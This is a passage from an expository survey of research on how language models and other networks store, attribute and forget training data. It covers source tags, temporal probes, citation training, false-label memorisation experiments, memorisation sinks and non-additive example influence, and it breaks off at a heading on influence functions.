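A model may already associate the word "directory" with accurate information. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, avoided this by using random six-character strings as tags, so that any difference between them had to come from their own training. They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced the names with random aliases. A definition consists of a tag, an alias and the name of a person. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages:

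1. Stage 1 contains definitions and questions with answers. For 1,000 people, the definition has the "reliable" tag and the answers fit the person it names. For another 1,000, it has the "unreliable" tag and the answers don't fit. As controls, 400 people have an alias and questions but no definition, and 400 keep their real names.
2. Stage 2 contains only definitions, with new aliases and new people. The reliable tag, the unreliable tag and a third tag that was absent from stage 1 each mark 320 of them. Another 240 people appear in neither stage.

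Every definition and every question is a separate training example, so the model can't copy the name from the prompt.

Suppose the reliable tag is "kmfqzt" and the unreliable one is "wpdhra". Stage 1 includes the definition "kmfqzt xyz Cleopatra" and, separately, a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". It also includes "wpdhra abc Socrates" and answers about abc that are false of Socrates, such as that abc lived in the UK. Linking xyz to Cleopatra helps the model predict the answers, while linking abc to Socrates hurts. Stage 2 adds "kmfqzt bgn Darwin" and "wpdhra qwe Curie". The researchers then ask what bgn and qwe did, without the tags. They count "Scientist" as correct for both because they score these answers against the person named in the definition, whatever its tag.

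Stage 2 has no questions, so nothing in it rewards the model for treating the two definitions differently. Yet the model answered more questions correctly about aliases like bgn than about aliases like qwe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report scores from 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groups of people, and describe the differences as small but significant. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, accuracy was lower but the gap was wider. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because stage 1 changed how the model learned in stage 2, although nobody had designed the training procedure to do that.

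The training loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags, so the model had learned the wording of both sets about equally well. However, it was better able to use one set than the other to answer questions.

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted reliability in stage 1. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the tag made no difference. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones.

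On the direct question about names, the model did better on definitions with the third, unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable tag. The main effect may therefore come from the model learning less after the unreliable tag rather than more after the reliable one. When the researchers trained on both stages' data together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one. They have no explanation for the difference.

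The effect first became noticeable in Pythia at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in a small language model trained from scratch on a toy task, and in an image classifier. The paper lists T5-3B as another replication, but its appendix reports the effect on only one of two datasets after two-stage training.

### How a tag can matter without being stored

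One possible mechanism concerns the direction of the gradients. A gradient step on a definition also changes the loss on questions about the same alias. To a first approximation,

change in question loss ≈ −η (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

where η is the learning rate, *g*₁ the gradient of the loss on the definition and *g*₂ the gradient of the loss on the question. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the definition also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the cosine between them after stage 1, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. It was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. Since the aliases and people were new and chosen at random, the tag is the likely cause. What produced this alignment during stage 1 is still unclear. One theory predicts that it weakens with larger batches, and the effect did, but so did the model's performance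 on everything else.

The model may instead store the tag with the definition and use it when answering questions. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations during questions about an alias to predict which tag had marked the alias's definition. The probe did no better than chance, which places the result in the top right cell of the table. This is only moderate evidence that the model had not kept the tag, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the researchers applied it to aliases from stage 1, not to the new ones from stage 2.

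The probe succeeded when the definitions put the alias first, then the tag, then the name. This fits the reversal curse, because the probe starts from the alias and has to recover the tag. A researcher who wants to recover a tag should therefore place it after whatever the probe will mention.

### Source labels in ordinary text

Warnings in plain English seem to have less effect than one might expect from these results. A news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes models trained on false claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. The models treated the claims as true even when the training documents presented them as fiction or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections reduced the average rate of belief across six claims, but only to 39.9%.

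The two findings are compatible, because the model in the tag experiment also partly learned the definitions marked as unreliable. But that experiment included 1,000 people for whom using such a definition made the training answers harder to predict. A warning at the top of a document adds no such penalty, which is probably why it has less effect.

Source labels can also speed up pretraining. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each document's web address reached the same average score on nine tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality made no noticeable difference, although *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a benefit from more finely graded quality scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources. That would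 resemble implicit meta-learning, but faster training does not show that the model can later identify a fact's source.

Putting a label at the start of a document can also make its facts harder to recall when the label is missing. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that such labels reduced performance when the test prompt was too short for the model to infer the missing label. A researcher who removes the label at test time should therefore also train a model on the same facts without labels. Otherwise, a fact that the model can recall only with its label may seem never to have been learned.

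### Does a model record when it learned something?

Every training example has a position in the training run, which acts as a kind of date even if the text doesn't state one. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested whether a model's activations reveal this position. They again gave famous people random aliases, this time 16,000, and divided the aliases into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about each group in turn, for five epochs per group. The test prompts used question forms absent from training, such as asking what an alias means.

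For each of the six groups, the researchers averaged the model's activations at a fixed token and layer. They then projected the six averages onto a line running from the last group's average to the first group's. The projected averages fell in the order of training. The choice of line largely guarantees the positions of the first and last groups, but the four groups in between would fall in the right order by chance only one time in 24. The order was right in all four runs shown, including two that were not used to set the line's direction.

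Averages can line up even when individual aliases overlap almost completely, so the researchers also trained probes on single aliases. They used 80% of the aliases to train each probe and the other 20% to test it. A probe distinguished the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the early ones. With more natural aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%.

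A probe could succeed for reasons that have little to do with time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked several:

| Possible confound | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The groups differed from the start | probe a model with no fine-tuning, or one trained on all groups mixed together | 50% accuracy |
| The probe can fit any labels | shuffle the labels | 50% accuracy |
| The signal needs repeated examples | one epoch with 20 different examples per person instead of five epochs with four | same accuracy |
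| Later groups produce larger activations or more confident outputs | balance the training data for the probe on six measures of the activations, and separately on seven measures of the output | little change at most token positions |

For the last check, they sorted the aliases into bins by all the measures in a set at once, then kept equal numbers from both groups in each bin. They compared a probe trained on these aliases with one trained on a random sample of the same size, because less data alone would reduce accuracy.

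These checks make a simple artefact unlikely, but the signal is not simply a date. Training on an early group again moved it to the "most recent" end, so the signal does not record when a group first appeared. Training a group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it in that direction. After 30 more epochs on all the groups mixed together, the probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, although the model had trained on both equally recently. The direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar aliases also put the groups in order. The researchers acknowledge that both signals might reflect some form of confidence. Strength of memory would explain much of this pattern, since newer and more frequently repeated facts have usually faded less.

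The signal is also tied more to the person than to the fact. In another experiment, every person appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. A model might therefore store information about when it last trained on Noel Adler without any lasting record of when it learned his code.

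The researchers then fine-tuned a model to say which of two stages an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this fine-tuning, so it can use the information in its outputs. The researchers do not claim that it does so when answering ordinary questions.

### Training a model to cite its documents

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to name the training document that supports an answer. They made 100,000 short documents out of facts about invented people, with each fact in only one document. Every document had an identifier built from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents. They then taught it to answer questions and cite identifiers for half of the documents, and tested it on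 the other half. During the test, a program restricted the model's citations to identifiers that existed.

Success depended on where the identifier stood:

| Position in the training document | Citations for the other half of the documents |
|---|---|
| At the beginning | poor, and answers were much worse too |
| At the end | poor |
| After every sentence | worked |
| At the end, with the model reciting the rest of the document before citing | worked |

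When the identifier comes only at the end of a document, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence links it to individual facts, but this adds about 80% more training text and makes the model worse at predicting ordinary English.

With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. Surnames could have helped it guess, but random eight-digit identifiers still gave 39.8%, far above the 1 in 100,000 expected by chance. The method needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

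This success did not carry over to realistic text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, identifying each by its title. Qwen-2.5-7B cited the papers and invented documents with a precision of only 2.4% when they appended the title to each passage, and 2.5% when they added it after each fact. On Wikipedia questions, precision was 24.1%, but a model without this training reached 20.0%, since the title of a Wikipedia article is often the name of its subject.

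Huang and colleagues' remedy, Active Indexing, adds generated exercises to the training data. Some exercises name a document and ask about its contents, and others ask a question and give an answer with citations. The exercises contained about seven times as many tokens as the original documents. Adding them raised precision to 32.6% on the papers and 24.4% on the invented documents. When the team trained on the invented documents alone, precision was still 40% for those with the least helpful titles, so the model was not merely guessing titles.

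They also measured how often the model's first choice of title was correct when it received different amounts of information:

| Model receives | Title appended | Title appended, more epochs | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| a question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| a question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

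More epochs helped the model complete a document with its title, but did not help it cite the document as the source of an answer. Exact copies of Hubble's biographies similarly helped most when the prompt closely matched the training text. A researcher who tests a source tag only with the original document may therefore greatly overestimate how well the model has linked the tag to the facts.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found no studies that used citations from a model's own memory to check facts. It takes this as a sign that researchers do not yet consider such citations reliable enough.

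### Why a correct citation need not explain the answer

As in the study of English verbs, a model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. A researcher could test this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change.

A citation has a similar weakness. Khalifa and colleagues' models first generate an answer, then an identifier that depends on the question and the answer. The identifier therefore cannot influence the answer, and the model could produce the two through largely separate associations. Huang and colleagues show that a model can cite a document for an answer it did not write. Their model cited documents more accurately for such answers than for its own, presumably because some of its own were wrong.

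In the data of Khalifa and colleagues, only one document stated each fact, so a correct answer probably came from that document. The researchers know this from how they built the data, and it would be just as true if the model had cited the wrong document. When several documents state the same fact, a correct citation shows only that the cited document supports the answer.

Suppose Adler's code appears in both the staff directory and his emails, and the model answers 2893 and cites the directory. The company could train another model without the directory entry. If that model still answers 2893, the entry wasn't necessary for the first model's answer, even if the citation is accurate. To avoid a separate training run for every employee, the company can put every code in the emails and toss a coin for each one to decide whether it also goes in the directory. If the model answers equally well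 for both groups, the directory adds little to its answers, even when it cites the directory.

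## Plant false labels to separate a rule from its exceptions

In the tag experiments, a false definition came with a tag that gave it away. A researcher can also plant false examples without any mark, so that a model can reproduce them only by storing them one at a time. Most of the training examples obey a rule, for instance that pictures of cats have the label "cat". The researcher picks a known fraction at random and gives each of these a wrong label, also at random. After training, two scores measure different things:

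- Accuracy on the false labels, meaning how often the model gives a planted example its planted label, measures memorisation.
- Accuracy on clean unseen examples, which have correct labels and were not in training, measures how well the model learned the rule.

A model that has learned only a rule can do no better than chance on a random code. On a false label it does worse than chance, because the rule gives a definite answer and that answer counts as wrong. With ten equally common classes and 10% false labels, the ideal scores would be:

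| What the model has learned | Whole training set | False labels | Clean unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rule only | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| the individual training examples only | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| the rule and its exceptions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The baseline depends on how the researcher draws the false labels. If they draw from all ten classes, one "false" label in ten is correct by luck, so a model that has learned only the rule scores 10% on them. With two classes, it scores 50%. The researcher must also choose which examples to mislabel without following a pattern. If they mislabelled only blurred pictures, and always in the same way, the model could learn a second rule about blurred pictures.

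### A small case

A model with four training points can hold both a rule and an exception. The inputs are x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the rule is that the label has the same sign as x. The researcher changes the label at x = 1 from +1 to −1. The least-squares line through the origin then has the slope

Σxy / Σx² = (2 + 1 − 1 + 2) / 10 = 0.4

The model could also store a correction for each training input, equal to the amount needed to fix the line's error there, and apply it only to that exact input. The model's answer would then be the sign of the line's output plus any correction.

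| x | Training label | Line | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 (false) | 0.4 | −1.4 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1 |
| 3 (unseen) | none | 1.2 | none | 1.2 |

The line alone misses the false label but gives the right sign for every new input. Adding the corrections makes the model fit the false label without changing its predictions for new inputs. Shrinking every correction to a fraction *t* of its size changes the total at x = 1 to 0.4 − 1.4*t*. The model stops reproducing the false label once *t* falls below 2/7, or about 0.29, but still reproduces all the correct labels even at *t* = 0.

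### From random labels to a rule with exceptions

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) randomised every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard image networks fitted the random labels perfectly but scored about 10% on test images, which is chance. The same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels, so the ability to memorise a whole training set doesn't prevent a network from learning a rule. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, but test accuracy fell as the random share rose.

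The result also depends on how long the network trains. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns before they fit noise. When some labels were random, accuracy on clean held-out images rose early in training, peaked, and then fell as the network fitted the false labels. A researcher who stops training at the peak will find a good rule and little memorisation, but much longer training may lead to a worse rule and more memorisation.

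*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a way to watch a model learn exceptions to a rule, using an artificial language of string operations such as reversing a sequence. Four pairs of operations take on a new meaning when they occur together. In the main experiment, each exception occurs 0.1% as often as the rarer operation in its pair. During training, the researcher checks whether the model first gives the ordinary rule's answer, and how much evidence it needs to learn the exception. Unlike a false label, the new meaning applies whatever sequence follows, so a model could learn it as a narrow rule instead of storing separate examples.

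*To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023), by Doshi, Das and colleagues, gives the clearest early example of one network learning both a rule and arbitrary exceptions. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2), and replaced a fraction of the training answers with wrong ones. Some networks reproduced all the wrong answers and still solved every unseen problem correctly.

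Doshi and colleagues could also tell which neurons had learned the rule and which had memorised the exceptions. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a network can solve this task with neurons whose weights rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases. Neurons without that pattern turned out to hold the exceptions. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on the corrupted answers and raised it on the correct ones. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, could make a network discard the exceptions during training. The network's training accuracy then dropped from 100% to the share of answers that were correct. However, in a network trained on photographs or English text, researchers don't know in advance what a neuron that has learned a rule looks like.

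### How one model divides its capacity

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out mathematically when a model can both learn a rule and memorise randomly labelled examples well. The inputs are lists of random numbers. A hidden linear rule labels most of them +1 or −1, and the remaining fraction ε, the "facts", get random labels. About half the facts agree with the rule by chance, so a model that learned only the rule would still get about half of them right.

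No setting gives a purely linear model both good recall of the facts and a good rule. Farné and colleagues then studied kernel regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training inputs. For large random inputs, this method behaves much like a linear model with corrections for individual inputs. Two numbers describe it: μ₁², the strength of the linear part, and μ⋆², the strength of the part that can fit individual inputs. A penalty λ discourages large weights.

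With squared-error loss, the prediction for a new input depends on μ⋆² and λ only through their sum. For a training input, the fraction of the line's error that the model corrects is

*t* = μ⋆² / (μ⋆² + λ)

Recall is therefore perfect as λ approaches zero. The rule is most accurate when

μ⋆² + λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With 10% facts, the right-hand side is 0.94μ₁². A kernel whose μ⋆² equals this value needs no penalty, so it can learn the rule as well as this method allows and recall every fact. If μ⋆² is larger, the model recalls every fact but learns a worse rule. If it is smaller, the model needs a penalty to learn the best rule, and the penalty weakens recall. In two standard kernels that Farné and colleagues compared, μ⋆² is 0.36μ₁² and 0.09μ₁². At the best setting for the rule, the formula gives *t* = 0.39 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so recall is much weaker with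 the second. With 20% facts, the ideal μ⋆² rises to 1.45μ₁².

Memorising the facts also makes these models improve more slowly on new inputs as the training data grow. When the data contain about two examples of the rule for every number in an input, the best error on new inputs is 20.8%, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.1%. But the error falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. An ideal learner of the rule would need only twice as much.

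Farné and colleagues also trained networks to tell real images of cats from dogs. The 6,144 training images included 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels, which served as the facts to memorise. After training each network, they froze everything except its last step, refitted that step with different penalties, and chose the penalty with the best accuracy on new cats and dogs. With random, untrained features, the refitted network got many of the cars' labels wrong. With features learned by a four-layer network, it got all of them right, and a two-layer network's features gave a result in between.

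The result shows that training can build features that serve both purposes, but false labels on cats would be a harder test. The rule doesn't cover cars, and a car looks quite unlike either animal, so the network can keep the facts separate from the rule without contradicting it.

### Are exceptions stored in the last layers?

A network that can hold both a rule and its exceptions might store the exceptions in a particular place. Networks process an input in successive layers, and several studies of image classifiers had concluded that early layers learn general features while the last few memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), using three image datasets and three kinds of network. They gave 10% of the training images a false label and trained the networks for 50 epochs.

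Maini and colleagues began by comparing gradients. Only a tenth of the examples had false labels, but their total contribution to the gradient was about as large as that of all the clean examples, and no layer stood out. The two groups' gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine mostly below −0.75 while the network was learning the false labels. They take this as a sign that memorising false labels works against learning the clean ones. But part of this pattern would arise anyway, because the gradient over all the examples is close to zero once training starts to settle, and the gradients of any two groups that make up the data must then nearly cancel.

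Their interventions on layers are better evidence. They took a finished network and returned one layer to its weights from an earlier epoch. The network had learned fewer than 20% of the false labels by epoch 30, yet the finished network could generally still recall them when a single layer was returned to its weights from before that epoch. Rewinding the last layers had little effect. The layers that mattered most varied between networks, but within a network they were much the same for false labels as for clean examples.

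Maini and colleagues also reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on clean examples only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the false labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them.

### Counting neurons

A memory spread over many layers could still involve few neurons. For each of 1,000 clean and 1,000 falsely labelled images, Maini and colleagues found the neuron that mattered most to the network's answer, switched it off, and repeated this until the answer changed. (In convolutional layers they switched off a whole channel, a group of units that detect the same feature.) They had to switch off an average of 5.1 neurons for a falsely labelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. These neurons were scattered over several layers, and switching off those for a falsely labelled image did less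 damage to the network's other answers than switching off those for a clean one.

These counts don't prove that about five neurons contain the memory. In the four-point case, the rule and the correction push the output in opposite directions at x = 1, so weakening the correction is enough to flip the answer. At x = 2 they push it in the same direction, so the answer stays the same if either is removed. A false label could likewise be easy to dislodge because the rule favours a different answer, even if many neurons help to store the label.

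Maini and colleagues then tried to decide in advance where the memory would go. In their method, example-tied dropout, some neurons are active for every image, and each image also has a small set of its own that switches on only when the network trains on that image. After training, they switched off all the image-specific neurons:

| Image collection | Clean training images, before → after | False labels, before → after | Test images, before → after |
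|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Ordinary dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, still let a CIFAR-10 network memorise 99.5% of the false labels. Many of the clean images that the network no longer classified correctly with example-tied dropout were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorised those as well. The experiment shows that training can steer memorisation into chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training separates it this way.

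### False labels in twelve language tasks

Dankers and Titov asked the same question about text in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024). They fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They gave 15% of the training examples a false label.

Before using their methods to look for memories, Dankers and Titov tested them on memories whose location was known. They trained models in which the task with false labels could change only two of the layers, while another task changed them all. Swapping layers with another model and retraining layers both identified the right ones very accurately. Gradients and probes ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time, and for one of the models gradients barely beat guessing. Dankers and Titov warn that this test favours the two successful methods,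 because it confines the memory to whole layers and those methods also work on whole layers. Even so, the result is a reason to give less weight to the gradient evidence from images.

Their swap replaces layers of the model trained on false labels with the same layers from a model trained on the true ones. It answers a slightly different question from the other interventions:

| Intervention | If the model keeps the false label | If the model loses the false label |
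|---|---|---|
| Return a layer to an earlier epoch | the layer's later changes were not needed | the layer may matter, or may no longer fit the layers around it |
| Retrain a layer on clean examples | the other layers hold enough information | unclear, since retraining may have found a different solution |
| Swap in a layer trained on true labels | that layer's knowledge of the false labels was not needed | the layer probably contributed, provided that clean accuracy holds |
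| Switch off single neurons | those neurons were not essential | those neurons were enough to tip the answer |

For most combinations of model and task, changing any single layer made the model lose fewer than 15% of the false labels. In the two cases that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, they had to change 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to remove all the false labels. This agrees with the retraining results on images.

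They also followed the examples through the layers. For each pair of classes, they drew a line between the average activations of the two classes. An example with a false label started near other examples of its true class and moved gradually towards its assigned class with each layer. Replacing the bottom six layers with layers trained on true labels stopped this movement in every task, while replacing the top six stopped it in only a few.

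Early layers mattered most in some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, while later layers mattered more in others, such as sorting news by topic. In general, the better a model did on new examples of a task, the deeper the layers involved in memorising its exceptions. Across all four models, the rank correlations were between 0.54 and 0.75, depending on the measures. The 12 tasks differ in many ways, so this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

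The findings on images and text are compatible, because a few influential neurons can be spread over many layers. Dankers and Titov did not count neurons, so it is unknown whether the small numbers found in image networks also apply to language models. Both studies trained for 50 epochs to make the models fit the false labels, so their results may not apply to an example that appears once in a long pretraining run.

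### Removing random strings and natural stories

A memorised story uses the same grammar and vocabulary as every other story, whereas a false label contradicts the rule and a random string has little to do with it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether this overlap makes memorised stories harder to remove. They trained language models with 344 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The training data contained 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times, so repeated stories made up 39% of the examples (12,800 of 32,800). In a second version of the data, they attached a string of random tokens to each of the 100 repeated stories.

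Ghosal and colleagues then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated sequences. One learns which neurons to switch off, and the other estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's predictions. They switched off the neurons with the highest scores and measured the loss on the repeated sequences and on new stories. The removal works well if it raises the loss on the repeated sequences and leaves the loss on new stories unchanged.

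With both methods, removing the natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the sequences with random strings. The contrast was greater for the method that estimates contributions, which removed the random strings very effectively but the natural stories poorly.

This is probably because a gradient step changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the neuron that feeds into it. A natural story activates mostly the same neurons as other stories, so memorising it changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary text. A random string produces a more unusual pattern of activity, so the model can memorise it through changes that have little effect on other text. Ghosal and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified linear network, in which training avoids a separate store because a shared solution needs smaller weights. However, the proof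 assumes that a shared solution can fit all the examples, so it illustrates the idea without establishing it for real language models.

The measure of forgetting is also biased towards random strings, because forgetting one can raise the loss much more than forgetting a story, even if both removals are complete. If a model chooses from 50,000 possible tokens, its loss on a random token it has not memorised averages at least 15.6 bits, far more than its loss on the next word of a children's story. The greater harm to new stories is firmer evidence of a difference, because both experiments measured it on ordinary stories.

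### Reserving neurons during training

If ordinary training mixes memorised text with general ability, a developer could try to keep them apart from the start. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by letting repeated stories change only one group of neurons and all other stories change only the rest. The model learned less from the repeated stories and had a higher loss on new ones. Switching off the group reserved for repeated stories made the model even worse, and the damage grew with training. The other neurons had learned while that group was active, so they depended on its output.

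Their own method, which gives the paper its name, builds on example-tied dropout. In each layer's feed-forward block, they trained 70% of the neurons on every story and kept the other 30% in reserve. Each story's identifier switched on a fixed selection of about 30% of the reserve, so about 79% of the block's neurons were active when the model trained on that story. After training, the researchers switched off the whole reserve.

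Memories collect in the reserved neurons because of forgetting. Training on other stories weakens the model's memory of a given story, but each reserved neuron is active for only 30% of them. Suppose, using invented amounts, that each appearance of a story adds 1 unit of memory to a neuron, and each example of another story removes 0.003 units if the neuron is active for it. After 128 appearances among 32,800 examples, a shared neuron, active for every example, would hold 128 − 98 = 30 units, while a reserved neuron would hold 128 − 29 = 99. Once the reserved neurons predict the story well, the loss on it is small, so further repetitions change the shared neurons little. A code visible in the prompt probably leaves little trace for the same reason.

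With ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With the reserve switched off, it rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons had probably kept some memory of these stories. The loss on new stories was about the same as after ordinary training, and lower than in a model trained without the repeated stories, so the shared neurons had also kept much of the general benefit of the repeated stories.

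The method depends on giving every copy of a story the same identifier. It still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but was much less effective at 50%. It also failed when each story used 70% of the reserved neurons, probably because they then forgot too much.

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with 5,000 repeated stories mixed in. Switching off the reserve closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and new ones. They did not test whether well-chosen prompts could still extract the stories. A partial rise in loss doesn't rule that out, so it would be useful to test exact recovery and exposure too.

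### Why random strings need a natural counterpart

Random strings are a good test of storage, but poor evidence of how easily a developer could remove a memorised article or email. A removal method tested only on random codes may look precise because the codes share so little with ordinary text. Tests with false labels may similarly mislead about where memories are located. A network may need few neurons to store these labels because, unlike a natural passage, they contradict what the rest of the network has learned.

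A company that wants to test a removal method on its email model should therefore plant ordinary paragraphs as well as codes, with zero-dose items of both kinds. To compare the two kinds of tracer fairly, it can divide the rise in loss by the largest rise that complete forgetting would cause:

share removed = (loss after removal − loss before) / (loss on zero-dose items − loss before)

Suppose removal raises the loss on the planted codes from 0.1 to 12.5 bits, and the loss on the zero-dose codes is 13.3 bits. The share removed is then 12.4/13.2, or 94%. If the loss per token on the paragraphs rises from 0.2 to 1.0 bits, against 3.0 for the zero-dose paragraphs, the share is 0.8/2.8, or 29%. The company should also measure the loss on new emails before and after removal, since switching off enough neurons would erase the tracers from any model.

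## Why one example's contribution cannot be followed through a network

Heavy nitrogen is a good tracer because cells neither create nor destroy it, so the amounts found in different places add up to the amount supplied. Each atom stays in its strand of DNA while the cell builds new strands, and heavy nitrogen barely alters the cell's chemistry. By contrast, a training example's effect on a model does not simply add to the effects of other examples, later training keeps changing that effect, and planting or removing the example changes what the model learns from the rest of the data.

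### Effects that do not add up

A model with two weights, u and v, can show the problem. Its output is f = uv for every input, and both weights start at 1. It trains on two examples, A and B, both labelled 1. The loss for a label y is ½(f − y)², and its gradient is (f − y)v for u and (f − y)u for v. Training takes one step at a learning rate of 0.1, using the sum of the two examples' gradients.

With both labels at 1, the output is already correct and nothing changes. Raising A's label to 2 makes f − y equal to −1 for A, so each weight rises by 0.1 and f becomes 1.1² = 1.21. Raising only B's label has the same effect. Raising both labels increases each weight by 0.2, so f becomes 1.2² = 1.44. The table compares this with a single-weight model, f = w, which also starts at 1.

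| Labels raised to 2 | Rise in f = uv | Rise in f = w |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| both | 0.44 | 0.2 |

For f = w, the separate effects add exactly, as they do for the label changes in the hat matrix. For f = uv, they add up to only 0.42, so 0.02 belongs to neither example alone. If A moves each weight by *a* and B moves each by *b*, then f = (1 + *a* + *b*)². Expanding this gives a term 2*ab*, which is 0.02 here and is zero if either example is missing.

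Counting A first gives A 0.21 and B 0.23, and counting B first gives the reverse. Averaging the two orders gives each example 0.22, which game theorists call its Shapley value. But this is a rule for dividing the total, and nothing in the finished weights, which are both 1.2, corresponds to the division. The same problem arises on a much larger scale in a neural network, because its layers multiply one another's outputs.

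### Later steps change what an earlier one left

Now suppose the model trains first on A, which has the label 2, and then on B. A's step raises each weight to 1.1 and the output to 1.21. If B has the label 1, that output is too high, and B's step lowers each weight to 1.077. If B has the label 2, its step raises each weight to 1.187, whereas B alone would have raised it to 1.1. A's contribution to each weight therefore shrinks from 0.1 to 0.077 in the first case and to 0.087 in the second. With f = w, it would shrink to 0.09 in both.

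Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the general rule for training by simple gradient steps. Let *r*ₜ be the rate at which the weights at step *t* would change if the researcher gave one example slightly less weight in training. Then

*r*ₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) *r*ₜ + (η/B) *g*ₜ

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, and *g*ₜ is the example's gradient if it is in the batch and zero otherwise. I is the identity matrix, and Hₜ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's average loss. Every step multiplies the old trace by a matrix that depends on the other examples in the batch and on the current weights, which all the earlier examples have affected. For f = w, the Hessian is always 1, so every step removes the same fraction of the trace. For f = uv, it contains the term 2uv − y, so example B's label affects how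 much of example A's trace remains.

Even a complete record of one training run would not establish an example's effect in general, because training again on the same data in a different order gives a different model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define an example's influence as a change in the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more between retrained models.

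A model can also start to reproduce an example only after it has trained on other text. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025), the researchers inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from ordinary web pages to see which addresses it would produce. Some addresses did not appear just after the model trained on them but did appear after it trained on other text. The researchers found 177 such cases, removed text with overlapping names from the later stretch of training, and repeated that stretch. Only 10 of the addresses still appeared. Some of the others would probably have disappeared after any change of data, because in a test of four addresses with fresh data, an address appeared in only about 36% of trials.

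### Influence functions

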